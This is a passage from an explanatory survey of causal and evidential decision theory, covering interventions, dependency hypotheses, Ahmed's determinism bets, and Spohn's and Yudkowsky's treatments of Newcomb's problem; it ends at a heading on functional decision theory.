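1. Before she considers any act, Cr(O = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By the same calculation, Cr(I = 1) = 0.5.
2. Conditioning on the intervention changes her credence in the hypotheses. By Bayes' theorem, Cr(H1 | I = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for H2.
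3. Within each hypothesis, the intervention is irrelevant to the outcome. The probability that O = 1 therefore stays at 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2.
4. Averaging with the new credences gives Cr(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The intervention raises the outcome's probability from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the agent is certain that intervening has no effect on the outcome. If the only alternative is to intervene against A, the same steps give the outcome a probability of 0.18 under that option.

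Suppose the outcome is worth 10 and performing A subtracts 1. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, A is worth 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 and the alternative 1.8, so the agent performs A. But A is worth 1 less than the alternative whichever hypothesis is true (8 against 9 under H1, 0 against 1 under H2). By performing A, the agent gains only evidence that the chances are good. A causal theorist would reject this choice for the same reason that she rejects taking one box, so conditioning on interventions is not enough to reproduce CDT.

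The reasoning that raises the probability is a sound way to form beliefs. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives the example of two meteorologists who forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai for the same day. The first gives each event a chance of 0.8, the second gives each a chance of 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. Someone who thinks the two forecasters equally likely to be right starts with a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, her credence that the first forecaster is right should rise to two-thirds, and her credence in bad air to about 0.67. The two events can therefore be correlated in her beliefs even if they are causally unconnected.

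Glymour and Meek mentioned a variant of this problem themselves, though Stern thinks they didn't fully appreciate its importance. Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu seem to propose that the agent keep the rival probability distributions separate instead of averaging them, which would preserve the independence in each. Stern replies that averaging is often reasonable, as when someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed gives heads a probability of 0.75. He first responded to the problem in 2017 by abandoning the single rule and averaging over causal hypotheses using the agent's original credences, much as Lewis had done.

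### Putting limits on the chances of choices

Stern has since come to think that Glymour and Meek's rule can survive if genuine choices meet a further condition. In the worked example, the intervention was evidence for H1 only because H1 gave it a higher chance than H2 did. Suppose that every hypothesis gives the intervention the same chance c. If αᵢ is the agent's credence in hypothesis i and Pᵢ is the chance according to that hypothesis, then

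Cr(I = 1 | O = 1) = Σ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(O = 1) / Σ αᵢ × Pᵢ(O = 1) = c

The agent's credence in the intervention is also c, so the intervention and the outcome are independent in her beliefs. For instance, if H1 and H2 both gave the intervention a chance of 0.5, conditioning on it would leave her credence in each at 0.5, and the outcome's probability wouldn't change.

Stern considers two conditions that would guarantee this. Under Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that she will take each option. Under Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if all her options have equal chances. The second condition reflects the idea that a choice isn't fully the agent's own if the existing chances favor one option.

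But people come to decisions with inclinations from their genes, upbringing and personality, and it seems strange to deny that they make genuine choices. Schwarz's deterministic agent fails Chance Indifference because her disposition gives one option a chance of 1. Philosophers also dispute whether an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts while she deliberates. Stern argues only that Chance Indifference would rescue Glymour and Meek's rule, not that it is true. He allows that if it is false, this might lead to a new argument against CDT from within the interventionist approach.

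### Choosing with knowledge of the future

Stern found cases where the interventionist approach fails, although Hitchcock's oracle had made exotic choice look like one of its strengths. In one case, devised by Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar rolls a die to pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood and will break down the door if he has to. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that her front door will be down tomorrow morning. She has to decide whether to kick it down herself, which would hurt her foot a little.

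Suppose that only she or the burglar could break the door. If she doesn't kick it, the fallen door means that the burglar chose her house, so the probability of a burglary is 1. If she kicks it, her kick explains the fallen door, and the probability drops to 1 in 1,000. Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't remove this correlation. The causal Markov condition makes separate causes independent only until someone conditions on their common effect, and the crystal ball has shown her that effect, the fallen door. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, she should therefore kick down her own door, even though she can't affect the burglar's die.

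In the *Guide*, Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. The resident supposes that something independent of both her and the burglar brings the door down, instead of conditioning on the fallen door. This removes the arrows into the door in the graph. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not she kicks the door, so she has no reason to kick it.

But the resident saw only that the door would be down, and she has no reason to think that an independent cause will be responsible. Stern accepts that she shouldn't believe this, but suggests that she should set aside the other possibilities while deliberating. His reason is that a genuine choice must be evidentially irrelevant to whatever the agent already takes as settled, an idea he finds in the philosopher Frank Ramsey. So the resident may be almost sure that she will be burgled or will kick the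 door, and still deliberate as if neither had anything to do with its fall. Stern notes that causal theorists may have to give up the Bayesian rule of conditioning on one's evidence to get their preferred answer. He takes no stand on whether that answer is correct.

Chance Indifference would give a reason for this restriction. If the chance of a kick is 0.5 beforehand, the crystal ball raises it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 0.999. The resident's options no longer have equal chances, so under Chance Indifference she has no genuine choice unless she treats the evidence differently.

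### Interventions that an agent could carry out

Even if choices are interventions, not every intervention is a choice open to the agent. In 2026, Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, proposed a way to exclude the ones that she couldn't carry out. Their example is an operator who can prevent a bad outcome by aborting a process. He aborts (H = 1) only if an alarm appears (A = 1) and he has enough time to respond (T = 1):

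H := A × T

B := 1 − H

Here B = 1 is the bad outcome. The alarm appears but the operator has too little time to act, so A = 1, T = 0 and the bad outcome occurs. The intervention do(H = 1) deletes the equation that represents this time limit, so it prevents the bad outcome and wrongly suggests that the operator could have done so.

Chakraborty and colleagues keep the causal model and add a description of what each agent can do. It lists the variables the agent controls, the conditions under which each action is possible, given what she can observe, and the resources each action uses up. A counterfactual outcome is feasible for an agent only if she could bring it about through a sequence of possible actions without running out of resources. If every action on the variables she controls is always possible and uses no resources, the account reduces to ordinary interventions on those variables.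 Deciding whether a suitable sequence exists within a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

The proposal is meant for assigning responsibility and advising people how to reverse an automated decision against them, but it is also relevant to Schwarz's muscle twitch. An agent doesn't control the fluctuations in her muscles, so they wouldn't be among her feasible actions. But the modeller has to specify in advance which variables she controls. Each action still works by replacing the equation for one of those variables, even when the agent's disposition fully determines that variable's value. The framework can therefore rule out acts the agent lacks the time or authority to perform, but it assumes she could have performed the others.

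## Dependency hypotheses and what may be held fixed

David Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms each developed a causal theory of choice that needs neither interventions nor graph surgery, more than a decade before Glymour and Meek proposed treating choices as interventions. The agent divides the possibilities by hypotheses about what she cannot influence and works out how well each act would turn out under each hypothesis. She then weights the results by how likely she thought each hypothesis was to begin with, so her act never counts as evidence for one hypothesis over another.

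### Averaging over hypotheses

These are Lewis's dependency hypotheses. If K is a dependency hypothesis and Cr(K) is the agent's credence in it, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A, K)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and V(A, K) is the value of performing A if K is true. If K leaves the outcome to chance, V(A, K) is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances given A. An evidential theorist would use Cr(K | A) in place of Cr(K).

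The formula works only if the hypotheses describe how outcomes depend on acts. In the earlier exam example, whether the student passes depends partly on whether she studies. If she divided the possibilities into "I pass" and "I fail", she would ignore that dependence and never study, because in either case she is better off having had the fun of not studying. The following three dependency hypotheses fit her chances of passing, which are 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't.

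| Hypothesis | Credence | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Studying is worth 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and not studying is worth 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, the same values as before.

Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. With credence q that it is full, the formula again gives 1,000,000q for taking one box and 1,000 more for taking both. Dividing the possibilities by whether the forecast is correct would favour taking one box, but a causal theorist rejects that division because the agent's choice helps determine whether the forecast is correct.

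Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes Lewis's short proof that an agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Suppose she could influence this. Then some hypothesis describes all of her influence, including any influence over dependency hypotheses. That hypothesis is true whatever she does, so she has no influence over which hypothesis is true, which contradicts the supposition. The proof requires hypotheses specific enough to describe all of her influence, and it concerns only causal influence.

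### Writing the hypotheses as counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper published a closely related formula in 1978. Write A □→ O for "if I were to do A, outcome O would follow". Then

EU(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × U(O)

with the sum running over the outcomes. Where an evidential theorist uses the probability of the outcome conditional on the act, Gibbard and Harper use the probability that a counterfactual is true.

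A dependency hypothesis can be written as a list of such counterfactuals, one for each act. For example, "she passes only if she studies" becomes "if she studied she would pass, and if she didn't she would fail". The student's credences in the hypotheses on which studying leads to a pass add up to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, which is her credence in "if I studied, I would pass". The two formulas therefore agree whenever each act would have a definite outcome. Lewis thought there was often no fact about which outcome an untried act would have had, so he allowed his hypotheses to specify only the chance each outcome would have if each act were performed.

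The idea of using counterfactuals goes back to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker (1980) thought that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has no reason to wish she had taken one box, since "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". He also pointed out that the formula can handle a correlation that is partly causal and partly not, even if the two parts cancel out.

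The formula is causal only if its counterfactuals do not backtrack from an act to its causes. Someone who thinks "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and filled the box" is backtracking. Eells objected that even if counterfactuals that don't backtrack give the right answers, they do so for the wrong reason. A smoker can disregard her lesion because she has no control over it, and she can know that without a theory of counterfactuals. Stern agrees. He also takes up a complaint from the causal theorist James Joyce that nobody can hold in mind a hypothesis as specific as Lewis requires, let alone judge its probability.

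### Causal models as the hypotheses

Stern's solution is to use causal models as the hypotheses. Each hypothesis K pairs a causal graph with a distribution of objective chances that satisfies the causal Markov condition, and

EU(a) = Σ Cr(K) × V(do(A = a), K)

The agent can leave most of the world out of her models, as long as she includes every common cause of the variables she does consider. She doesn't have to know which graph is correct either. Two models of the smoking lesion fitted the same survey data, one in which the lesion causes smoking and one in which smoking causes the lesion. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, the models give these expected utilities:

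| | Lesion causes smoking | Smoking causes lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −2.1 | −4.6 |
| Abstain | −3.1 | −1.4 |

Let p be the agent's credence that smoking causes the lesion. Smoking is worth −2.1 − 2.5p and abstaining is worth −3.1 + 1.7p, so she should smoke only if p is below about 0.24. Because p is her credence before she considers any act, the comparison doesn't change if deciding to smoke is evidence for one of the models. This is how Stern avoids the problem in his numerical example, where an intervention seemed worthwhile only because it was evidence for a favourable hypothesis about the chances.

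Schwarz noticed that Stern's formula removes non-causal correlations twice. Weighting by original credences removes any correlation between the act and the hypotheses, and the do-operator removes correlations within each hypothesis. Schwarz argued that this makes the do-operator redundant. In Newcomb's problem, an agent could use two causal models with the same graph, one giving a full box a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. This is reasonable, since the contents are already settled when she chooses. Because each model makes the contents certain, conditioning on her act can't change their probability, so ordinary conditioning within each model makes taking two boxes worth 1,000 more than taking one. The causal theorist no longer has to find a suitable intervention, so fully determined choices and random muscle twitches cause no difficulty.

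After a conversation with Stern, Schwarz largely withdrew this argument. Causal modellers usually accept the Minimality Condition, which forbids any arrow that can be removed without violating the Markov condition. In a model where the box is certain to be full, its contents are independent of the forecast, so the arrow from the forecast to the box violates Minimality. One could insist that the contents still depend on the forecast, but that would require unorthodox conditional probabilities that already include the causal facts. The alternative is a single orthodox model in which the forecast is usually right, but conditioning on the act in that model favours taking one box, so the causal theorist needs an intervention again. The redundancy argument still works for Lewis and Skyrms, whose hypotheses can be propositions about what is in the box. It fails only if the hypotheses must be orthodox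 causal models.

### A bet on the distant past

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are clearly outside the agent's influence, because someone filled it yesterday. The distant past and the laws of nature seem to be outside her influence too. But in *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz points out that facts an agent can't control may together imply a fact she can control. If the laws are deterministic, they and the state of the world long ago together imply what she will do now, so she can't consistently hold both fixed while supposing that she acts differently.

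Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, bases an argument against CDT on this point. In his paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billie offers Suzie a choice between two bets on P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. The payoffs in dollars are as follows.

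| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | 1 | −10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, so a causal theorist uses the same credence p in P for both acts. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is therefore better by 9 dollars, whatever p is.

But Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she lowers her hand, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins a dollar. If she raises it, P is false and she loses a dollar. Suzie knows all this beforehand, so an agent following EDT would take Bet 2. Under CDT, she should choose a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and take a dollar from her every time.

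Ahmed assumes that Suzie's choice is free at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her. He says that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2, including causal theorists, who denied that CDT favours Bet 1. This informal poll is weak evidence about what is rational, but it shows a contrast with Newcomb's problem, where many causal theorists are happy to defend the choice that leaves them poorer. Ahmed's case also requires no extraordinary predictor, only an agent who believes in determinism and still makes decisions.

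### Small miracles

The causal theorist's calculation assumes that P's truth value would have been the same whatever Suzie did. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals gives a reason for this assumption. In that theory, A □→ C is true if, among the possible worlds where A is true, C holds in those most similar to ours. Similarity depends first on avoiding large and widespread violations of our laws, then on matching our world's particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then on avoiding small violations.

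Ahmed illustrates this with Richard Nixon at his washing machine. Suppose he doesn't press the button. In the nearest worlds where he does, history is exactly like ours until just before he presses it. Then a "small miracle" occurs, perhaps the firing of a neuron in his brain that didn't fire in ours, and afterwards events follow our laws again. Likewise, the nearest worlds where Suzie raises her hand and the nearest worlds where she lowers it all have the same distant past, so P has the same truth value in all of them.

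A causal theorist can accept this theory and take Bet 1. The miracle comes before the act, so the act doesn't cause it, and Suzie needs no power to break the laws of nature. But she has to give weight to outcomes that require the laws to fail. If she is in fact going to lower her hand, the worlds in which she raises it and wins 10 dollars all contain a miracle, while if she is going to raise it, no miracle is needed and she loses a dollar. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 amounts to a bet at ten to one that the laws will be broken in the next few minutes, although Suzie is certain they won't be.

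In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed pairs this case with one in which the agent bets on the laws directly. In Williamson and Sandgren's version (*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, 2021), a scientist who is almost certain of a deterministic system of laws L must end a paper by endorsing or denying L. She cares only about being right, so being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0. Clearly she should endorse L. But if we evaluate what would have happened by allowing small miracles, then denying L would be right whenever endorsing it would be.

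1. She endorses L, and L is true. In the nearest world where she denies it, the past is the same, so a small miracle has broken L. Her denial would have been right.
2. She denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. L is then true in the nearest world where she endorses it, and that world has the same past as her own. If L were also true in her own world, the same past and laws would have made her endorse it. She didn't, so L is false and her denial is right.

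So she is at least as confident that denying L would be right as she is that endorsing L would be. Under Gibbard and Harper's formula, she may therefore deny L no matter how confident she is that L is true.

### Letting the past vary

Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman hold the laws fixed instead. On their view, if someone had acted differently in a deterministic world, the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Dorr argues that this is less strange than it sounds because only minute details would differ, such as the exact arrangement of atoms. If Suzie had raised her hand, the state of the world in 10 million BC would not have determined that she lower it, so P would have been false. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the answers Ahmed wants.

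The drawback is that counterfactual dependence no longer matches causal dependence. The distant past would depend on Suzie's hand, although her hand doesn't cause anything there. Ahmed thinks that a theory using such counterfactuals doesn't deserve to be called causal. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that philosophers should give up CDT in favour of a decision theory based on counterfactuals. Gallow (2024) replied in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Hedden's proposal is a version of CDT, not a rival. The disagreement is partly about a name, but also about whether causation has any role in choice beyond helping an agent work out which counterfactuals are true.

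Another way to make the past depend on the act is to change the theory of causation. On the agency theory of Peter Menzies and Huw Price, an act causes whatever remains correlated with it when a free agent controls the act directly. Suzie's act would then cause the state of the world in 10 million BC, and CDT would favour Bet 2. Ahmed accepts that his argument doesn't apply to anyone who holds this theory, but they must accept that, if determinism is true, everything people do affects the distant past.

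Williamson and Sandgren raise a different difficulty for Dorr and Goodman. Suppose the scientist's paper is about whether the universe was once in a particular state H, and she is convinced that determinism is true. On Dorr and Goodman's view, if she endorses H and is right, then had she denied it, the past would have been different and H would have been false, so she would have been right to deny it too. Their view avoids the problem for the laws, but the same argument applies with H in place of L, so she may deny H even if she is almost certain of it.

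### Keeping both fixed

Williamson and Sandgren would hold the past and the laws fixed by allowing impossible worlds. In the nearest world where the scientist denies L, the past is unchanged and L is still true, even though together they imply that she endorses L. To limit the contradictions in such worlds, Williamson and Sandgren count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. Endorsing L would then be right exactly when L is true. The dependency hypotheses are "L is true" and "L is false", and endorsing L is worth Cr(L), as it should be.

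This solution gives up the principle that whatever follows logically from an act's consequences is also one of its consequences. Each of "the past would have been the same", "the laws would have been the same" and "I would have denied L" is true of the scientist's alternative, but the three are inconsistent. Schwarz considered a similar proposal in 2014 and worried about how to value a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value depends on what the agent cares about in that world, such as whether she is right. That seems good enough for a bet on the laws, but it would be harder to apply if the contradiction involved what she cared about.

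They also offer a solution without impossible worlds, in which the scientist is betting on whether L is true in the actual world. A miracle in some other world wouldn't change the actual world, so it can't make her denial right. Boris Kment objected that someone could specify a bet on L without this reference to the actual world.

Williamson and Sandgren reply that this wouldn't be a coherent decision. They propose that a dependency hypothesis should count only if it would still be true whichever act the agent performed. Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. The reasoning with small miracles implies that she would be right whether she endorsed L or denied it. This hypothesis is true, but it might not have been if she had denied L, because L would then have been false and endorsing it might have been wrong. Lewis's proof doesn't exclude the hypothesis, because the scientist has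 no causal influence over the laws. The new requirement excludes it, but leaves her without advice about that bet.

Neither solution helps Suzie. Her proposition P already refers to the actual laws. If the past and the laws both stay fixed, P does too, so Bet 1 is still worth 9 dollars more.

### Excluding outcomes that the laws forbid

Two of the outcomes in Suzie's table can't happen. If P is true she won't raise her hand, and if P is false she won't lower it. Without those outcomes, she chooses between losing a dollar and winning one. Ahmed answers that a causal theorist can't leave them out. Suzie gives P some credence before she decides, and CDT uses that same credence when she considers raising her hand.

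Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that this is true of ordinary CDT and modify the theory. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent excludes each combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that would violate the laws. For each act, she then rescales her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they sum to 1, and calculates expected utility as before. With Ahmed's payoffs, the only remaining hypothesis for Bet 1 is that P is false, so its expected utility is −1. The only one for Bet 2 is that P is true, so its expected utility is 1, and Suzie takes Bet 2.

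In their own example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. Someone offers her a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. By the ordinary formula, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. But Simone also knows that if H is true, the past and the laws determine that she refuses the bet. She can therefore win the car only if the laws fail, and under the selective theory the bet is worth −$10.

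In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, an incorrect forecast breaks no law, so the agent excludes no outcomes and still takes both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson need this difference to answer the charge that they use the act as evidence about the past, as EDT does. They say they exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, and that this futility follows from the agent's beliefs about what the laws allow, not from the evidence her act would give her.

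This distinction is reasonable when Suzie is certain of the laws, but harder to defend when she is only nearly certain. Suppose she is 99% confident that P determines one act and that its falsity determines the other. If she excludes only outcomes that she is certain would break the laws, she excludes nothing and should take Bet 1, so losing one percentage point of confidence reverses the advice. If she also excludes outcomes that would very probably break the laws, she needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the choice open.

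Joyce defends CDT by arguing that cases like Suzie's aren't decisions at all, which means CDT gives no advice about them. Jordan Howard Sobel had already argued in 1988 that an agent facing an infallible predictor can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. In Joyce's words, someone who divides the possibilities so that each one entails a particular act is "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". An agent can still decide whether to take an umbrella, because "rain" and "no rain" leave both acts open. But Suzie's payoffs depend on what the past determined, so she has to divide the possibilities in a way that settles her act.

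Sandgren and Williamson object that people in such cases can still need different advice. They imagine a choice between A1 and A2 with three possible pasts.

| | P (determines A2) | Q (determines A1) | R (determines A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| A2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q and Ian is practically certain of R. According to Sandgren and Williamson, Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1, and telling them both that there is nothing to decide would be unhelpful. This is persuasive in Ian's case. Barbara's case is odder, because the advice is to do something she is practically certain she will not do.

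Ahmed's other answer to those who blame determinism is a case in which the laws are only probabilistic. They make a proposition Q about the distant past 20% likely given that Suzie performs A1, and 80% likely given that she performs A2. A1 pays 3 dollars if Q is true and loses 1 if it is false, while A2 pays 1 dollar if Q is true and loses 3 if it is false. A1 is better by 2 dollars in either case, so a causal theorist chooses it. But its conditional expectation is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.20, and A2's is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20. No outcome breaks a law, so the selective theory excludes none of them. Since both acts are possible whether or not Q is true, it is also hard to deny that Suzie faces a decision.

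### Whether one theory can give both answers

Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory in a wide class he calls suppositional allows an agent both to bet sensibly on the laws and to take both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Suppositional theories evaluate each act by supposing that the agent performs it and adjusting her probabilities to fit. If he is right, a causal theorist can't get both results by changing how she supposes an act.

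Melissa Fusco defends CDT by questioning an assumption in Elga's proof. Elga assumes that a causal theorist evaluates the acts in both of his cases by counterfactual supposition, starting from the same probabilities. Fusco argues that ordinary conditioning can replace some of this supposition. She treats the laws as predictors of what the agent will do, and points out that in CDT an act's value can change as the agent gains evidence about which act she will choose. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* also keeps CDT but makes it sensitive to context. Kment agrees with Ahmed that existing versions of CDT fail in these cases, and proposes a new theory intended to give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's answer in his two bets.

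Ahmed concludes that an agent shouldn't hold the past fixed at all. Suzie should think of herself as choosing between a world in which P was true all along and one in which it was false all along. Usually the pasts of the worlds she chooses between differ only in microscopic details she doesn't care about, but here she has bet on them. If she applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, she is choosing between a world in which the box was probably full all along and one in which it was probably empty. She then has no reason to hold the box's contents fixed, so the argument for taking both boxes no longer works.

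## Which variable to replace: the act, the agent's make-up or the output of its computation

Ahmed gives up surgery and conditions on the act, so that the contents of Newcomb's box vary with what the agent does. An agent who keeps surgery can also let the contents vary, by replacing a variable other than the act. The surgery procedure does not determine which variable she should replace.

In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon models a beach where the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out whether more people would have come if last Wednesday had been sunny, she sets the sunshine variable, ignores the season and keeps the day at Wednesday. The English question must first be translated into variables, a step that Salamon admits her method skips. This is easy for the beach, but for an agent who wonders what would happen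 if she took one box, Salamon finds three plausible variables to set: the physical act, the physical make-up that produces it, and the output of the abstract computation that the agent carries out.

### Three graphs of the same problem

An agent who replaces her act follows CDT. Her graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from her act to the payoff and a separate path from the prediction through the opaque box to the payoff. Nothing connects her act to the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Her graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma has arrows from her act and her twin's act to the payoff, but none from her act to her twin's, so she defects.

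An agent's make-up, which Salamon calls its innards, is the circuitry between its senses and its movements. If the predictor scanned that circuitry before filling the box, arrows run from the make-up to both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting the make-up to the one-boxing kind gives a 0.99 chance of a full box, and setting it to the two-boxing kind gives a 0.01 chance. Twins who have never examined each other, however, have separate make-ups. If both came from one factory, arrows run from the factory's design to each make-up, but surgery on one make-up deletes the arrow into it and leaves the other twin unchanged, so an agent who compares actions by setting her own make-up defects. She would cooperate only if her make-up physically influenced the twin's act, for example because the twin had scanned her.

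To replace the output of her computation, the agent adds a variable for it. Arrows run from this variable to her act, to the forecast of a predictor who simulates her, and to the act of any twin who carries out the same computation. Setting the variable to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, which is worth 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is worth 1.

| Variable replaced | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Defect |
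|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Make-up | 990,000 | 11,000 | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Output of the computation | 990,000 | 11,000 | 2 | 1 |

Here q is the probability that the box is full, and p is the probability that the twin cooperates. The arithmetic of surgery is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of which variable is replaced and which arrows lead out of it.

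A difficulty specific to replacing the make-up is that the advice depends on which parts of the agent's body the modeller counts as make-up. In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion is a separate variable that influences the make-up, surgery cuts the arrow between them, the chance of cancer stays at 0.31 and the agent smokes. But a lesion is a physical part of a person, so the modeller could instead count it as part of the make-up. Choosing a smoker's make-up then includes choosing the lesion, the chance of cancer is 0.8 for that make-up and 0.1 for the other, and the agent abstains.

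### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn (2012), who had been a firm two-boxer since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal theorists should take one box. His argument uses a variable much like Salamon's make-up. He distinguishes the act from the decision, which is the whole state of mind, the beliefs and desires that end in an intention. Causal theorists usually include only the act in their graphs, with no arrows into it. Spohn adds an earlier variable for the decision, which causes the act and may have other effects too. He calls the result a reflexive decision graph because the agent's model now includes her own deciding.

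Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how adding the extra variable can change which option is better. A scientist will pay you 10,000 dollars if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. In a graph that contains only the scan, the drinking and their results, drinking only makes you ill. You would therefore refuse at noon, and because you know this tonight, you can't form the intention. If the graph also contains a decision made before midnight, with arrows to the scan and to the drinking, deciding to drink is better because it brings the money as well as the illness.

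Spohn draws Newcomb's problem the same way, with the decision as the common cause of the act and the prediction. Every arrow is an ordinary causal one that runs forward in time. If the prediction matches the decision 99% of the time, deciding on one box is worth 990,000 and deciding on two is worth 11,000. In Eells's earlier graph, the common cause is instead an unknown factor that influences both the prediction and the decision. The agent's self-knowledge then removes the correlation between act and prediction, as in Eells's treatment of the smoking lesion, so she takes both boxes.

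Spohn also relates his graph to the usual one, which has no decision variable. When he removes the decision, the act and the prediction are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. He draws it from the act to the prediction, against the order of time. He calls this a "shadow arrow", the trace of a hidden common cause, and denies that it represents backward causation. Surgery on the act would delete an arrow from the prediction to the act, but it leaves this one in place, so an agent who replaces her act in the smaller graph still finds that taking one box is better. The arrow's direction determines this answer, so the argument for that direction has to come from the larger graph.

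Spohn would not draw a shadow arrow for every correlation. He would smoke if a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer, but he would abstain if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, because deciding to smoke would then cause the harm.

The argument works best for the toxin puzzle, because the scientist asks for a decision by midnight. In Newcomb's problem, people usually hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, and a decision made then can't have caused the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious, because an agent who is still undecided in front of the boxes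 has no earlier decision to replace. The argument also doesn't extend to the twins as described, since neither twin's decision causes anything in the other.

### Two calculators and one unknown product

Modelling the twins requires a variable that is in neither twin's head. Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that such variables are needed even when nobody is making a decision. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone trustworthy has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of one half.

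You already know the complete physical state of both calculators, so by the causal Markov condition, a purely physical graph makes their displays independent. The probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would be 0.25, and a bet paying 100 dollars on that combination would be worth 25 dollars, though no sensible person would pay ten cents for it. To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a variable for the product, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody observes this variable directly, but anyone who reads one screen learns its value and can predict the other screen.

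In Yudkowsky's graph, the variable for the abstract number represents someone's ignorance of what her own beliefs imply, so a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need it. He adds it because this kind of ignorance obeys the same rules of dependence and independence as ignorance about causes. The arrows seem to suggest that the number itself changes a screen, but he rejects that interpretation.

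He then treats a decision as the output of a computation. Andy is an agent whose mind runs as a program that others can copy. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the whole experiment and fills the box according to what the copy does. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who has inspected Andy's program but can't run it would still expect Andy and the copy to make the same choice, just as with the calculators. Her graph therefore needs a variable for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's. In timeless decision theory (TDT), Andy uses this graph too and chooses by setting that variable.

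Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games. When another player takes one box, Bob correctly infers that the box is full. On his own turn, he deletes the connection between act and prediction and evaluates each act as if it had no bearing on the prediction. Yudkowsky objects that Bob uses one graph for everyone else and another for himself, and asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Bob can fairly reply that he uses the first graph to form beliefs and the second to measure the effects of his act. He still expects any two-boxer, including himself, to find the box empty. Yudkowsky's other objection is harder to answer. Bob has to imagine a program and its exact copy giving different outputs, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein later raised about the twins.

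### Functional decision theory

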